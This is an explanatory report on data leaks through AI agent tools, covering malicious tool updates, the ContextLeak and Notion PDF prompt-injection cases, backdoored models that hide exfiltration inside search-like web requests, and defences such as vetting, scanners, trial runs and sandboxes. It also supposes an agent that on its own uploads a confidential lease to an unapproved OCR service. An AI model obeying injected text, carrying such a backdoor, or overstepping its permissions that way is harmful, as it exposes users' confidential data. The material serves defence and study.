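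When the target was the user's request, the agent selected the malicious tool for 92% of these users (about 184). The text it passed matched the original almost word for word, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the target was conversation history, the selection rate was 89% and the match score was 0.85. ToolHijacker, an older method designed only to get a tool selected, came close, with a selection rate of 83%, but the history it obtained scored just 0.54. The match scores cover only cases where the agent selected the tool, so they overstate what an attacker would get across all users.

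The attack also worked when the victim's agent ran on a different model from the one the researchers had trained against, so replacing the model may not stop the leak. The leak is visible in the harness log, where the call to the PDF extractor includes the lawyer's question and an hour of earlier conversation, neither of which the extractor needs. A person reading the confirmation box could also notice this, which was impossible with version 2.4.

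The publisher supplied both the description and the code, so this is a supply-chain compromise. It also works only if the model does what the attacker wants, so a more careful model would make it less likely to succeed. But Jia and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to resist manipulative descriptions were often worse at choosing among harmless tools, and that scanners that judge a tool by its name and description gave insufficient protection.

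### Instructions hidden in a PDF

In September 2025, researchers at CodeIntegrity showed that the new agent in Notion 3.0, an application for notes, documents and databases, could be made to leak data. According to The Decoder's *Notion 3.0's new AI agents can be tricked into leaking data* (2025), they made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid text in it resembling an internal work instruction. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, also collected confidential client data and sent it to the researchers' server.

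The model put the client data into a web address, and Notion's built-in web search tool fetched that address, as it was meant to. An uncompromised copy of the tool would have done the same. The log of such an attack would show a search unrelated to summarising customer feedback.

In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security writer Bruce Schneier attributes the weakness to the model's inability to tell authorised commands from untrusted data. He therefore regards any AI that may encounter hostile input as vulnerable, so changing the model is unlikely to fix the problem, even if the new one ignores the commands in this PDF.

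Schneier also describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together make an agent vulnerable to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Version 2.4 needs only private data and an outside connection. Even if the contracts team had written every PDF itself, with no hostile text in any of them, the extractor would still have uploaded them all.

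Notion's response, which The Decoder added to its article on 22 September, covered both the model's input and the agent's permissions. The company improved how it detects injected instructions, including those in attachments, and began to require a user's approval before the agent opens suspicious or model-generated links. Administrators can also turn off the agents' web access.

### An agent that picks an outside service by itself

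The next case is hypothetical and involves no attacker. A scanned lease is so faint that version 2.3 returns almost no text. The agent also has a general tool for making web requests, which it uses to find a free online OCR service and upload the pages. It gets readable text back and writes the summary. The lawyer gets a good summary, but the lease is now on a server that nobody at the company approved.

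The web request tool and the OCR service both worked properly, and the service only processed the pages the agent sent it. The failure was the agent's decision to upload a confidential document, together with the permissions that let it do so. Another model, or the same model on another day, might have reported that the scan was unreadable instead.

Replacing the faint scan with a legible one would stop this leak, because the agent would no longer need another OCR service. Replacing the Notion PDF with a harmless one would stop that leak too. To tell these causes apart, the investigator has to check the extractor's output for instructions. Output with only a few garbled words suggests that the agent was looking for a way to finish its task.

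Better instructions can help in this case. If the team tells the agent never to send contracts to outside services, the model has a rule that applies to the step it is about to take. The model may still break the rule, so the team would also want to limit which addresses the web request tool can reach.

### A model with a planted backdoor

The model itself can be the compromised component. Many organisations download open models that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular kind of work). A fine-tuner can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains certain triggers.

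*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes such models, built to show that an agent could be made to leak in this way. When a request contained certain ordinary words from the user's field, the model called a tool that reads stored information about the user, then encoded that information and put it in a web request that looked like a search. It also answered the user's question, so the visible reply gave almost no sign of the theft. The tests used invented user data and ran the tool calls in a closed environment.

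The tests covered three open models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, in three fields. On requests containing the trigger words, the backdoor activated 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. On general requests it activated by accident about 1% of the time with a one-word trigger, and at most 0.3% of the time with a trigger of two or more words. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by only 0.9%, so an ordinary quality check would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

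Given these results, an investigator should run the substitution test with the original lease and the lawyer's exact request. Suppose the trigger is a pair of words common in leases. If general questions activate the backdoor by accident 0.3% of the time, there is an 86% chance that 50 of them will all fail to activate it. The original lease and request would probably activate it on the first attempt. The replacement model must get the same words, because otherwise a run without a leak could mean only that the trigger was missing.

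A leak that stops when the model changes could also come from the model's poor judgement, as with the free OCR service. The best comparison is with the model the fine-tuner started from. If the fine-tuned version repeatedly looks up stored data and sends it out in response to particular words, and the original never does, the fine-tuning probably introduced the behaviour. Zhang and Pei also suggest checking tool-call inputs for long, opaque strings and data taken from the agent's memory.

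This is a model failure because the model constructs the harmful call. It is also a supply-chain compromise because the behaviour came with a component that someone else supplied. The team therefore has to stop using the model and examine anything else it obtained from the same source.

### Tool Integrity and the other properties

Qu and colleagues offer a more formal way to divide these cases. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and a secure agent should similarly preserve the user's intent when it turns a request into actions. They name four properties an agent needs to do this.

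- **Tool Integrity:** the system keeps every tool, skill or script to its documented behaviour. Besides contact with unadvertised addresses, this rules out reading unrelated files, changing stored data outside the documented scope and running extra commands.
- **Instruction Integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data Flow Integrity:** the system tracks sensitive data and blocks calls that would carry it to an unauthorised destination.
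- **Judgment Integrity:** irrelevant material that an outsider adds to a document doesn't change the agent's decision about it.

By these definitions, version 2.4 violated only Tool Integrity, because the model's call was correct. The Notion attack violated Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity. The agent that chose a free OCR service violated Data Flow Integrity, even though it was trying to do what the lawyer wanted. A ContextLeak tool violates Data Flow Integrity when the model copies the conversation into its call, and Tool Integrity when the tool's code sends it to the attacker.

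A backdoored model fits Qu and colleagues' account less well, because they trace every threat to untrusted data or untrusted tools, and a model that arrived with a harmful behaviour is neither. Its actions still violate Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity, but a team that used only those two sources as its checklist would not check where the model came from.

Tool Integrity is a requirement on the whole system, including the software that runs the tool. Version 2.3 behaved as documented, but nothing in the team's setup would have stopped it from behaving differently. Strictly speaking, the team lacked Tool Integrity even before version 2.4 exposed the gap.

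Qu and colleagues compared eleven defence systems against the four properties. CaMeL, one of the six built for general agents, fully enforces Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity by fixing the sequence of tool calls from the user's request, before any untrusted text can influence it. None of the six provides Tool Integrity, and the five systems built for OpenClaw provide it only partially.

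### Where OWASP puts the five cases

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's ten categories, ASI01 to ASI10, with real incidents as examples. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, explains how each risk arises.

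Version 2.4 belongs in ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which Sotiropoulos describes as covering unvetted or modified outside components that bring in hidden behaviour. His slide summary includes both models and tools, so the backdoored model and a ContextLeak tool belong there too.

The Notion attack is an example of ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which attackers hide new goals in material the agent reads, including PDFs. The agent that uploads a lease to a free OCR service fits best under ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which covers harmful uses of legitimate tools. Sotiropoulos mostly describes attackers causing this misuse, but TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also lists ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as causes, and neither requires an attacker.

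An OWASP category doesn't establish the technical cause. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI04, an attacker plants material that makes a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting service, return output suggesting further actions. The agent treats the suggestions as guidance and carries them out with its own credentials. The tool's code may be exactly what its publisher intended, in which case a clean copy would produce the same result. The substitution test would then give the same pattern as for the Notion PDF, although OWASP places the two in different categories.

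*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) uses "supply chain" even more broadly. It divides supply-chain attacks into tool and data supply chains, and puts injected context in the second group. By that definition, the Notion PDF is also a supply-chain attack. An incident report that uses the term should therefore also name the component that failed and state whether the model took part.

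### Objections to blaming the tool

The model chose the extractor and gave it the lease, but the lawyer's request required an extractor, the harness offered only one, and the model passed it only a file path. A script that made the same call would also have caused the upload.

The objection is stronger when the model chooses the malicious tool over competing tools because of a manipulative description. The investigator can test this by giving the malicious tool a plain, accurate description and running the task again. If the model then chooses another tool, the description contributed to the leak.

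The harness also allowed the connection. A rule limiting the extractor's network access would have stopped version 2.4 from uploading anything. But similar rules on outside connections could have blocked the Notion leak, the upload to the free OCR service and the backdoored model's web request, so the missing rule doesn't help the team tell which of these failures occurred. The code in version 2.4 attempted the upload, and the missing rule let it succeed. The team needs to fix both, because blocking one address leaves a hostile program running under a lawyer's account.

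A third criticism is that a capable agent could have read the tool's code before using it. But nobody had asked it to, and a review might have missed the upload anyway. Qu and colleagues note that analysing code without running it can miss behaviour that is disguised or depends on the situation. Jia and colleagues report that existing code scanners are weak at finding behaviour that appears only when a tool runs inside an agent. The agent would also have to repeat the review whenever the tool or one of its libraries changed.

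If the team had assigned the agent to review each release and the agent had missed the upload, the model would have failed at that task. The team would then need to fix both the poor review and the malicious tool.

### Cause and responsibility

The remaining objection is that the term "supply chain" lets a careless company present itself as the victim of a bad supplier, even though it installed a stranger's code, gave that code access to every contract and accepted an update without reviewing it.

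The cause of a leak and the responsibility for it are separate questions. An investigator can establish the cause by replacing parts of the system and checking whether the leak recurs. This test can't settle responsibility, which depends on who could have prevented the leak, what they knew and what they had committed to do.

Suppose two companies receive version 2.4 on the same day. One compares each release with the last before installing it, but misses the upload code because it is well disguised. The other installs every update automatically on a machine that holds its whole contract archive. The technical cause is the same, but the second company bears much more responsibility for the loss.

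In OWASP's material, Sotiropoulos tells organisations not to load third-party models or tools without a sandbox or attestation, which means verifiable evidence of where a component came from. Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman, quoted in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, complains that MCP servers don't appear in companies' system inventories and don't go through the usual vendor risk assessment. Skipping these precautions is a failure by the company that installs the server, even when a publisher wrote the harmful code.

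Several parties can share responsibility for version 2.4. The publisher wrote or released the upload code. The contracts team, or whoever manages its computers, allowed the release and gave it network access. The harness developer may have run tools with the user's full permissions by default, and a marketplace may have listed the release without checking it. Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on contracts and the country.

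Cause and responsibility can also differ when no supplier is at fault. If the agent uploads a lease with faint print to a free OCR service that works as advertised, the immediate cause of the leak is the model's decision. But the company is still largely responsible if it gave the agent unrestricted web access and never told it that contracts were confidential.

### Why a better model would not have stopped this leak

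Retraining the model or improving its prompt would not have stopped the leak in version 2.4, because nothing in the model's context distinguished the two versions, 2.3 and 2.4. A model trained to refuse the extraction call under version 2.4 would refuse it just as often under version 2.3, so the agent could no longer read PDFs.

An instruction such as "never send contracts outside the company" would not prevent the leak either. The model would obey it, since it only asks a local tool to extract text. The leak would also happen with a larger model or one from a more safety-conscious developer.

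The team could change this by giving the model new information, such as a warning from the harness that the extractor has started contacting an outside address. The model might then refuse to call the tool. But the check that produced the warning would already have detected the problem, so the harness could block the tool without involving the model.

Each of the other cases needs a different repair. More resistant models can reduce leaks like the ContextLeak and Notion ones, but can't be relied on to prevent them. Clear instructions and narrower permissions address the case where an agent chooses its own OCR service. A backdoored model needs replacing, because backdoors survived later safety training in earlier work that Zhang and Pei cite. A team that tried to train the behaviour away would have no simple way to know whether it had succeeded, since the model would behave normally until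 someone used the trigger words.

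## Checking a tool before it is installed

The contracts team could have learned a good deal about the extractor before it handled a real contract, by asking six questions in this order:

1. Does the agent need the tool at all, or will a local program do the work?
2. Who publishes it?
3. Where does the processing happen?
4. What do the terms let the publisher keep, and for what purpose?
5. Which addresses does the code contact?
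6. What leaves the machine in a trial run with marked documents, which are fake documents that each contain a unique trace?

The review starts with the questions that take the least effort to answer, because a bad answer to any of them can rule out the tool before anyone reads code. The code and the trial run give the best evidence about a local tool but very little about a hosted one, so for a hosted tool the team has to rely mainly on the publisher and its terms.

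### Whether the agent needs the tool

Many PDFs already contain their text, and only scanned pages need OCR. If 160 of the team's 200 daily contracts are digital files and 40 are scans, a plain text extractor with no network code can handle the 160. A third-party OCR tool would then process only the 40 scans, and a leak would expose a fifth as many contracts as if the tool processed all 200.

Some models can also read page images directly. If the team's model can, the team could send the scans to the model's provider, which already receives the contract text. The provider would then see signatures and handwriting too, but no additional company would receive the documents.

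This question matters more for a hosted tool, because every document leaves the machine even if the operator is honest. A local OCR program that misreads a few more words may still be good enough to find a termination clause.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organisations to keep a list of approved plugins and to restrict who can enable them. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) covers governance workflows for choosing servers. A list also saves work, because the next lawyer who wants OCR can use a tool that has already been approved. These checks show how much the team would lose if a tool were malicious, but not whether it is.

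### Who publishes it

The safest way to find a package is through the publisher's own website, because a search by name can turn up an impostor's package. Someone who checked with Postmark would have learned that the company had not published the npm copy of its server.

The team should also look at what else the account has published. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 confirmed cases from ClawHub that came from only 50 accounts. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills they confirmed in two other skill directories to a single actor who imitated known brands. One harmful upload is therefore a good reason to reject everything else from the same account. A clean record is weaker evidence that a tool is safe, as postmark-mcp showed.

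A marketplace's own security checks don't replace checking a tool before installing it. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills that flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, and 89.8% of those stole data. Nobody had previously disclosed 262 of the confirmed cases, which were in three registries that claim to run security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh. The Isle of Man centre suggests asking a marketplace how it reviews add-ons, how quickly it removes bad ones and how it alerts users.

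If the team knows little about a tool's publisher, it can still examine the code when the tool runs locally. The publisher of a hosted tool will hold the team's documents, so it needs to be a company the team can identify and sign a contract with. Otherwise, the tool is unsuitable for confidential contracts.

### Where the processing happens

A tool's description is a poor guide to where it processes documents. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a PDF tool that closely resembles version 2.4 of the extractor. Its description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. They don't allege that the developer meant to deceive. The developer may have used "local" to describe only the file, but a hurried reader would think the conversion was local too.

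To measure how often this kind of mismatch occurs, the researchers had a language model compare tools' descriptions with their code. They asked it in one prompt whether the two agreed and in another whether they conflicted, then used a further prompt to settle any disagreement. On 400 real examples that people had checked, 96% of the mismatches the model reported were genuine, and it found 97.5% of the genuine mismatches. Across 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, it reported a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

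This figure covers much more than leaks. The most common fault was that a tool did less than described. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools, and included heavy resource use and changed files as well as data sent out.

A better check for a local tool is to disconnect the machine from the network and give the tool a scanned page. If extraction fails, the tool probably depends on a remote service. The PDF tool that Shi and colleagues found should fail, because its code sends the file elsewhere for conversion. Success shows only that the tool can work offline. Version 2.4 would pass, since it reads the page on the machine and uploads a copy separately.

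The team learns nothing new about a hosted tool by disconnecting the network. It is more useful to ask whose servers receive the file, because an OCR service may pass pages to another company's model. CUNY names Amazon's Bedrock in its notice, but a customer cannot independently confirm such an answer.

### What the terms allow

Terms reveal what a publisher has promised and what it has reserved the right to do. They can't reveal what it actually does.

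The phrase to look for is "service improvement", or anything similar. It can cover counting error messages, and it can also cover employees reading pages or the company training a model on them. A clause that lets the publisher use submitted content to improve its services would permit everything version 2.4 does, for as long as the publisher likes. The team should therefore look for these points:

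- how long the publisher keeps the original file, the extracted text and any backups
- whether it uses documents for training, and whether a customer has to opt in or opt out
- whether employees or subcontractors can read the documents
- whether deletion covers copies that have already gone into a training set
- whether the publisher can change any of this without the customer's agreement

How long a hosted service keeps files greatly affects how many a break-in could expose. If it keeps them for 30 days, it will usually hold a month's worth of the team's contracts, about 4,200, and a break-in at the operator would expose them all. If it deletes each file after extraction, the same break-in might expose a handful.

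For a hosted tool, the terms are the main evidence of how the provider handles documents, and they give the team something to enforce. A local package may come with only a software licence that doesn't mention documents, in which case the publisher hasn't promised not to collect them. A "service improvement" clause for a supposedly offline tool is a warning sign, because the publisher can learn from the tool's use only if the tool sends data back.

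Even clear terms settle only the publisher's side, and the team still has to check that its own contracts allow the sharing.

### Which addresses the code contacts

For a local tool, a reviewer can list every outside address in the code and its libraries, then ask what each is for. An offline extractor should have none, so even one needs an explanation. The reviewer should read the package that the team will install, since it may differ from the code the publisher shows on GitHub.

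Liu and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills they studied did things their documentation didn't mention. Undocumented network addresses were the most common of these hidden features, at 47.2%. An address that appears in the code but not in the documentation is a useful warning sign, though an honest developer may have forgotten to mention an update check.

The list can also miss leaks. Code can assemble an address while it runs or get one from a server, and a tool can leak through an address it legitimately uses, as postmark-mcp did. Some leaks involve no outbound request in the tool's code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) counts a tool's results and logs among the places where private data can escape, and reports leakage risks in 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers (12.4%). These risks are paths in the code along which data could escape, not observed leaks.

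The only address the team sees for a hosted tool is the operator's. If the tool comes with a small connector program, the team can examine it, but will learn only how documents reach the operator.

### What scanners catch

Few teams have time to read every library, so most will use a scanner. The most detailed test of scanners on agent tools is MalTool, by Hu and colleagues, which covers 13 harmful behaviours. Five involve stealing data or credentials, four involve tampering with data or downloading programs, and four make the system slow or unusable.

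The researchers had language models write 100 harmful tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. A test program ran every candidate and accepted only those that did the intended harm. The researchers then inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public MCP directories and kept another 4,846 real tools as a benign comparison. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did the harm while still doing their advertised job, as version 2.4 does.

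The table shows results for six scanners and for a combined scanner that flags a tool if any of the six does. It shows misses on real tools with harmful code inserted, and false alarms on benign productivity tools.

| Scanner | Missed: sends its inputs out | Missed: uploads a local file | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 16.8% | 12.7% | 58.5% |
| Semgrep | 62.6% | 59.9% | 12.5% |
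| Tencent A.I.G | 46.9% | 49.0% | 35.3% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 13.6% | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66.0% | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Combined scanner | 9.3% | 7.5% | 61.2% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged none of the 1,300 standalone malicious tools and only 4 of the 1,300 altered ones that the researchers submitted. A clean antivirus result is therefore almost no evidence that a tool is safe. Bandit and Semgrep are general code checkers, and the Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup scanners were built for agent tools.

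Cisco's scanner was good at detecting altered tools that sent data to outside addresses, but it missed 90% of those that searched for stored credentials and all of those that planted false database records. Passing its scan is weak evidence that a tool is free of harms other than exfiltration. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and Ji (2026) found a similar pattern with their own scanner for skills, which detected 93% of data exfiltration, 42% of prompt injection and none of the attacks that damaged the machine with common shell commands.

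The combined scanner had the highest overall accuracy, 81.4%, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because the test contained 7,027 harmful tools and 1,147 benign code repositories.

Real attackers can also disguise their code, an advantage this test doesn't measure. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that disguised code defeats many static scanners.

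### Why most flagged tools may be clean

Harmful tools are much rarer among real candidates than in a test set, so a scanner's warning is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose a company is considering 1,000 productivity tools, 10 of which leak data. The table applies MalTool's rates for tools that send their inputs out.

| | Combined scanner | Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking tools caught, out of 10 | 9 | 9 |
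| Clean tools wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 606 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged tool leaks | 1.5% | 69% |
| Chance that an unflagged tool leaks | 0.24% | 0.14% |

A tool flagged by the combined scanner has only a 1.5% chance of leaking, up from 1% before the scan, because the scanner also flags most clean tools. If a person needs an hour to investigate each flagged tool, the combined scanner creates about 615 hours of work, compared with 13 for Cisco's scanner. A tool that passes Cisco's scanner is also slightly less likely to leak than one that passes the combined scanner, even though Cisco's misses more leaking tools. The combined scanner passes only 384 of the 990 clean tools, so the one leaking tool it misses makes up a larger share of those it passes.

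The extractor in version 2.4 takes only a file path as input and uploads the PDF itself, so MalTool's row for uploading a local file fits it better. At that row's rates, the combined scanner still catches 9 of the 10 and Cisco's catches 8.

Real miss rates could be quite different from these figures. Language models wrote the harmful code, the researchers inserted it where it would always run, and it sent data to a test address on the same computer. An attacker might put the upload where it runs only occasionally, or use an address that looks more or less suspicious.

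The researchers also counted false alarms by repository, and the benign repositories held about four tools each. Each extra tool gives a scanner another chance to raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate for a single tool may be lower than 61.2%. The 0.4% rate for Cisco's scanner comes from one flagged repository out of 224, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 25 of every 1,000 clean tools instead of 4. A few of the "benign" tools might also be harmful, although two of the researchers inspected 200 that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

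The assumed 1% share of leaking tools may be too high. Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%), which they treat as a lower bound. If 16 in every 10,000 tools leaked, Cisco's scanner would catch 14 of them and wrongly flag about 40 clean ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. In Liu and colleagues' data, the best method that only read the code was correct for at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged, close to the 1.5% in the example.

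A scanner is therefore useful for choosing which tools to examine first, but its result alone isn't enough for the team to accuse a publisher or approve a tool.

### A trial run with marked documents

A trial run shows what the tool does when it handles a document. For the extractor, the team would write a few fake leases, each with an invented company name, email address and reference number that appear nowhere else. It would then run the tool on a separate machine that has no real documents or passwords, can't reach the company's network, and records the destination and size of every connection.

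1. Start the extractor and leave it idle. Any connections at this stage are probably update checks or usage reports.
2. Use a short script to extract marked PDFs of very different sizes, such as 1, 3 and 9 MB.
3. Compare the outgoing traffic with the file sizes. Encryption will probably hide the content, but if the traffic rises in step with the files, the tool is almost certainly sending them.
4. Put other marked documents and fake passwords in nearby folders, and check whether the tool reads them.
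5. Repeat with faint scans, handwriting and stamped pages, and again with the machine's date moved forward.

The team should let the tool's connections through in at least some runs, since the documents are fake and some code does nothing when it can't reach its server.

If a tool legitimately uses an outside service, the team also has to check what that service received. For postmark-mcp, that would have meant sending a test email and looking at Postmark's delivery log.

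A trial can miss code that runs only sometimes. Suppose a publisher collects just the 2% of pages that are hardest for its OCR to read, and the team tests with ordinary pages. A 20-page trial would have a 67% chance of showing no uploads, and the team would need about 149 pages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing with deliberately difficult pages would probably reveal the uploads much sooner.

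Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake credentials, for at most 60 seconds each, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. Warning signs appeared in 762 skills, and two researchers reviewed those by hand to reach the 157 confirmed cases. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed skills, 93.2% contained triggers that the run had not set off. A dormant trigger isn't proof of malice, but 60 seconds is clearly too short for a trial.

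Trial runs also help to identify false alarms. In a pilot described in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran 25 skills that a scanner had flagged with high confidence. They confirmed harmful behaviour in 18, found that 3 were legitimate security-testing tools, and got inconclusive results for the other 4.

### SkillDetonate

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, which automates this kind of trial for skills. An agent carries out the skill in an isolated container while software records what each process does at the operating-system level. When the skill tries to read a file listed as sensitive, such as a stored password, SkillDetonate returns a marker instead of the contents and tracks where the marker goes.

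Once a process reads marked data, SkillDetonate treats everything the process later writes as marked too, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide it. The model receives only the marker, which lets SkillDetonate trace data that passes through the model's context. SkillDetonate reports a leak when marked data goes to an address outside an approved list. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too.

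On a synthetic set of 150 malicious skills, each in three versions, SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2% of benign samples. When it did not track sensitive data, detection fell only to 95.8%, but false alarms rose to 16%. Many benign skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and a leaking skill differs only in that data from the file reaches the network.

Average detection was 87.3% on 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Ji and colleagues had left out another 81 skills whose harmful effects they couldn't reproduce in their container. If all 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. The 2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on three false alarms in 150 samples. In the example of 1,000 tools, 87.3% detection and 2% false alarms would mean catching 9 leaking tools and wrongly flagging 20 clean ones.

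Most misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no harmful behavior to observe. A dangerous skill can therefore look clean when tested with a cautious model, yet may do harm when a less cautious one loads it. Other skills did nothing because they needed a live server, a key or an account that the container lacked. A few took longer than the 15-minute limit.

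SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is acceptable for a check before installation. To use it on the PDF extractor, the team would have to add its marked leases to the list of sensitive files. The extractor might also stop with an error before it reached the upload code, because it would receive a short marker instead of a PDF. A simpler test for this tool is to give it a fake but readable PDF and measure the size of its traffic.

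### Trial runs of hosted tools

A hosted tool's operator receives the marked document by design. The trial can show whether the harness sends anything else, such as the lawyer's question, and whether a connector program reads other files on the machine.

Testing a tool before installation reveals very little about what its operator does with documents afterwards. The team can give the tool a fake lease containing an email address that appears nowhere else. If mail arrives at that address, someone or something has taken it from the lease, but if none arrives, the team still doesn't know what the operator did with the lease. If the operator lets customers list their stored files, the team can also check whether the lease disappears by the promised deletion date, though the list shows only what the operator chooses to display.

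### A decision on the PDF extractor

Suppose the contracts team applies the checks to three candidates: the offline version 2.3, a fresh installation of version 2.4, and a hypothetical hosted OCR service.

| Check | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | For 40 scans a day | For 40 scans a day | Only if local OCR can't read the scans |
| Publisher | Identifiable, with no bad releases | The same publisher | A company that will sign a contract |
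| Processing | Works with the network disconnected | Works with the network disconnected | On the operator's servers |
| Terms | No mention of collecting documents | "To improve OCR", with no retention period and no way to refuse | 30-day retention, and use for "service improvement" |
| Addresses | None found | One undocumented upload address | The operator's address; code unavailable |
| Trial run | No connections | Outgoing traffic rises with file size | The marked lease reaches the operator, as expected |

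The team should reject version 2.4 even if it passes a scan. The trial shows that it sends every document off the machine, and nobody with the authority to approve that has done so.

It should also reject the hosted service on its current terms. The team could reconsider if the operator agreed in writing to delete each file after extraction and never to train on it, and if the team's contracts with other companies allow an outside processor.

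Version 2.3 is acceptable for the scans. The approval should cover only that release and the exact libraries used in the trial, and any update needs a new decision. The trial can't rule out code that activates at a later date, so the team should also run the tool without network access, which an offline extractor doesn't need. The Isle of Man centre recommends an inventory of each plugin's version and what it connects to. The entry for this tool should read "version 2.3, no connections", so that anyone who later sees a connection knows it is wrong.

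If the team had found version 2.4 first, it would have less reason to trust version 2.3. The trial shows what version 2.3 does, but the same publisher later added an undisclosed upload. Version 2.3 will also stop receiving security fixes, which matters for a program that opens files from strangers. In that case, the team should use version 2.3 only until it finds another offline extractor, and should run the same checks on the replacement.

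## Limiting what a tool receives and where it can send it

The contracts team approved version 2.3 on the condition that it runs without network access. That condition also protects the team if the approval was a mistake. If version 2.4 replaces version 2.3 inside a sandbox with no outside connection, its upload code fails and the contracts stay on the machine. Qu and colleagues treat this kind of runtime enforcement as part of Tool Integrity.

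### A sandbox for each document

The team can confine the extractor in five steps.

1. Run the extractor in its own sandbox, such as a container, which gives a program a separate view of the files and the network. A local MCP server that uses stdio can return its results without a network connection.
2. Give it one file. The sandbox should hold a read-only view of the lease and none of the team's other documents.
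3. Keep credentials out. A subprocess normally inherits environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The sandbox should start without them and without the user's home folder.
4. Block every outside connection, including lookups of internet names, because a lookup also sends text to outside servers.
5. Delete the sandbox after each document. An extractor with lasting storage could save contracts and upload them when someone next turned on the network to install an update.

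With Docker, a common program for running containers, one command does all of this:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v "$PWD/contracts/inbox/lease-0417.pdf:/in/lease.pdf:ro" \
  pdf-extractor:2.3 /in/lease.pdf
```

The first line gives the container no network access, lets it write only to temporary space in memory, and deletes it when it exits. The second line gives it read-only access to a single file. Docker doesn't pass the user's environment variables to the container by default.

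A harness usually starts an MCP server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so the team would need a small wrapper tool that offers `extract_text` to the model and starts a new container for each call. If each container takes one second to start, this adds a little over three minutes a day for 200 documents.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes that a compromised agent could send out sensitive files if there were no network limits, and that without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, an extractor that can write to the user's home folder could change a startup file that another program later runs with normal network access.

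Some OCR programs download language data when they first start, which fails in an offline container. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a similar problem with a separate setup phase. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this phase can use the network to install software, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts. The contracts team could likewise download the language data while building its container, then disconnect the network before giving the container any contracts.

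Two weaknesses remain. First, a container shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a hostile program could escape through a flaw there. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier but starts more slowly. Second, the extractor returns text to the model, and a hostile publisher could put instructions in that text telling the agent to send the lease through another tool. The agent's other tools therefore also need limits on which addresses they can contact.

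The team should test the sandbox before using it. It can replace the extractor with a short script that tries to read a neighbouring file and open an outside connection, and both attempts should fail. Qu and colleagues cite work by the security company Snyk on sandboxes that didn't enforce their configured limits at runtime, so checking the settings file isn't enough.

### Whether a tool's own declaration can set the rule

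The harness could apply these limits more easily if each tool had a reliable label showing whether it needs the network. The closest thing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the `openWorldHint` annotation, but an untrusted server can set it falsely. In their March 2026 post on annotations, the MCP maintainers explain that it defaults to true, so a client should assume that a tool without the annotation interacts with external systems. However, many servers don't set annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

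The maintainers point out that "external" could mean anything beyond the machine or anything beyond the company's network. Two honest publishers might therefore give different answers for an extractor that uses an OCR server in the same office.

A true value also covers very different tools. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* sets it to true for all of the company's MCP tools because they reach Outreach's own servers. A tool that can browse the whole web would have the same value, as would an OCR service that deletes each page immediately and one that keeps every page for training.

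The harness can still use the hint. It can generally accept a value of true, because a publisher has little reason to claim falsely that its tool contacts outsiders. A publisher hiding an upload would set the value to false, but the harness can respond to a false value by cutting off the tool's network access. This doesn't affect a tool whose declaration is accurate, and if the tool stops working, the declaration was wrong.

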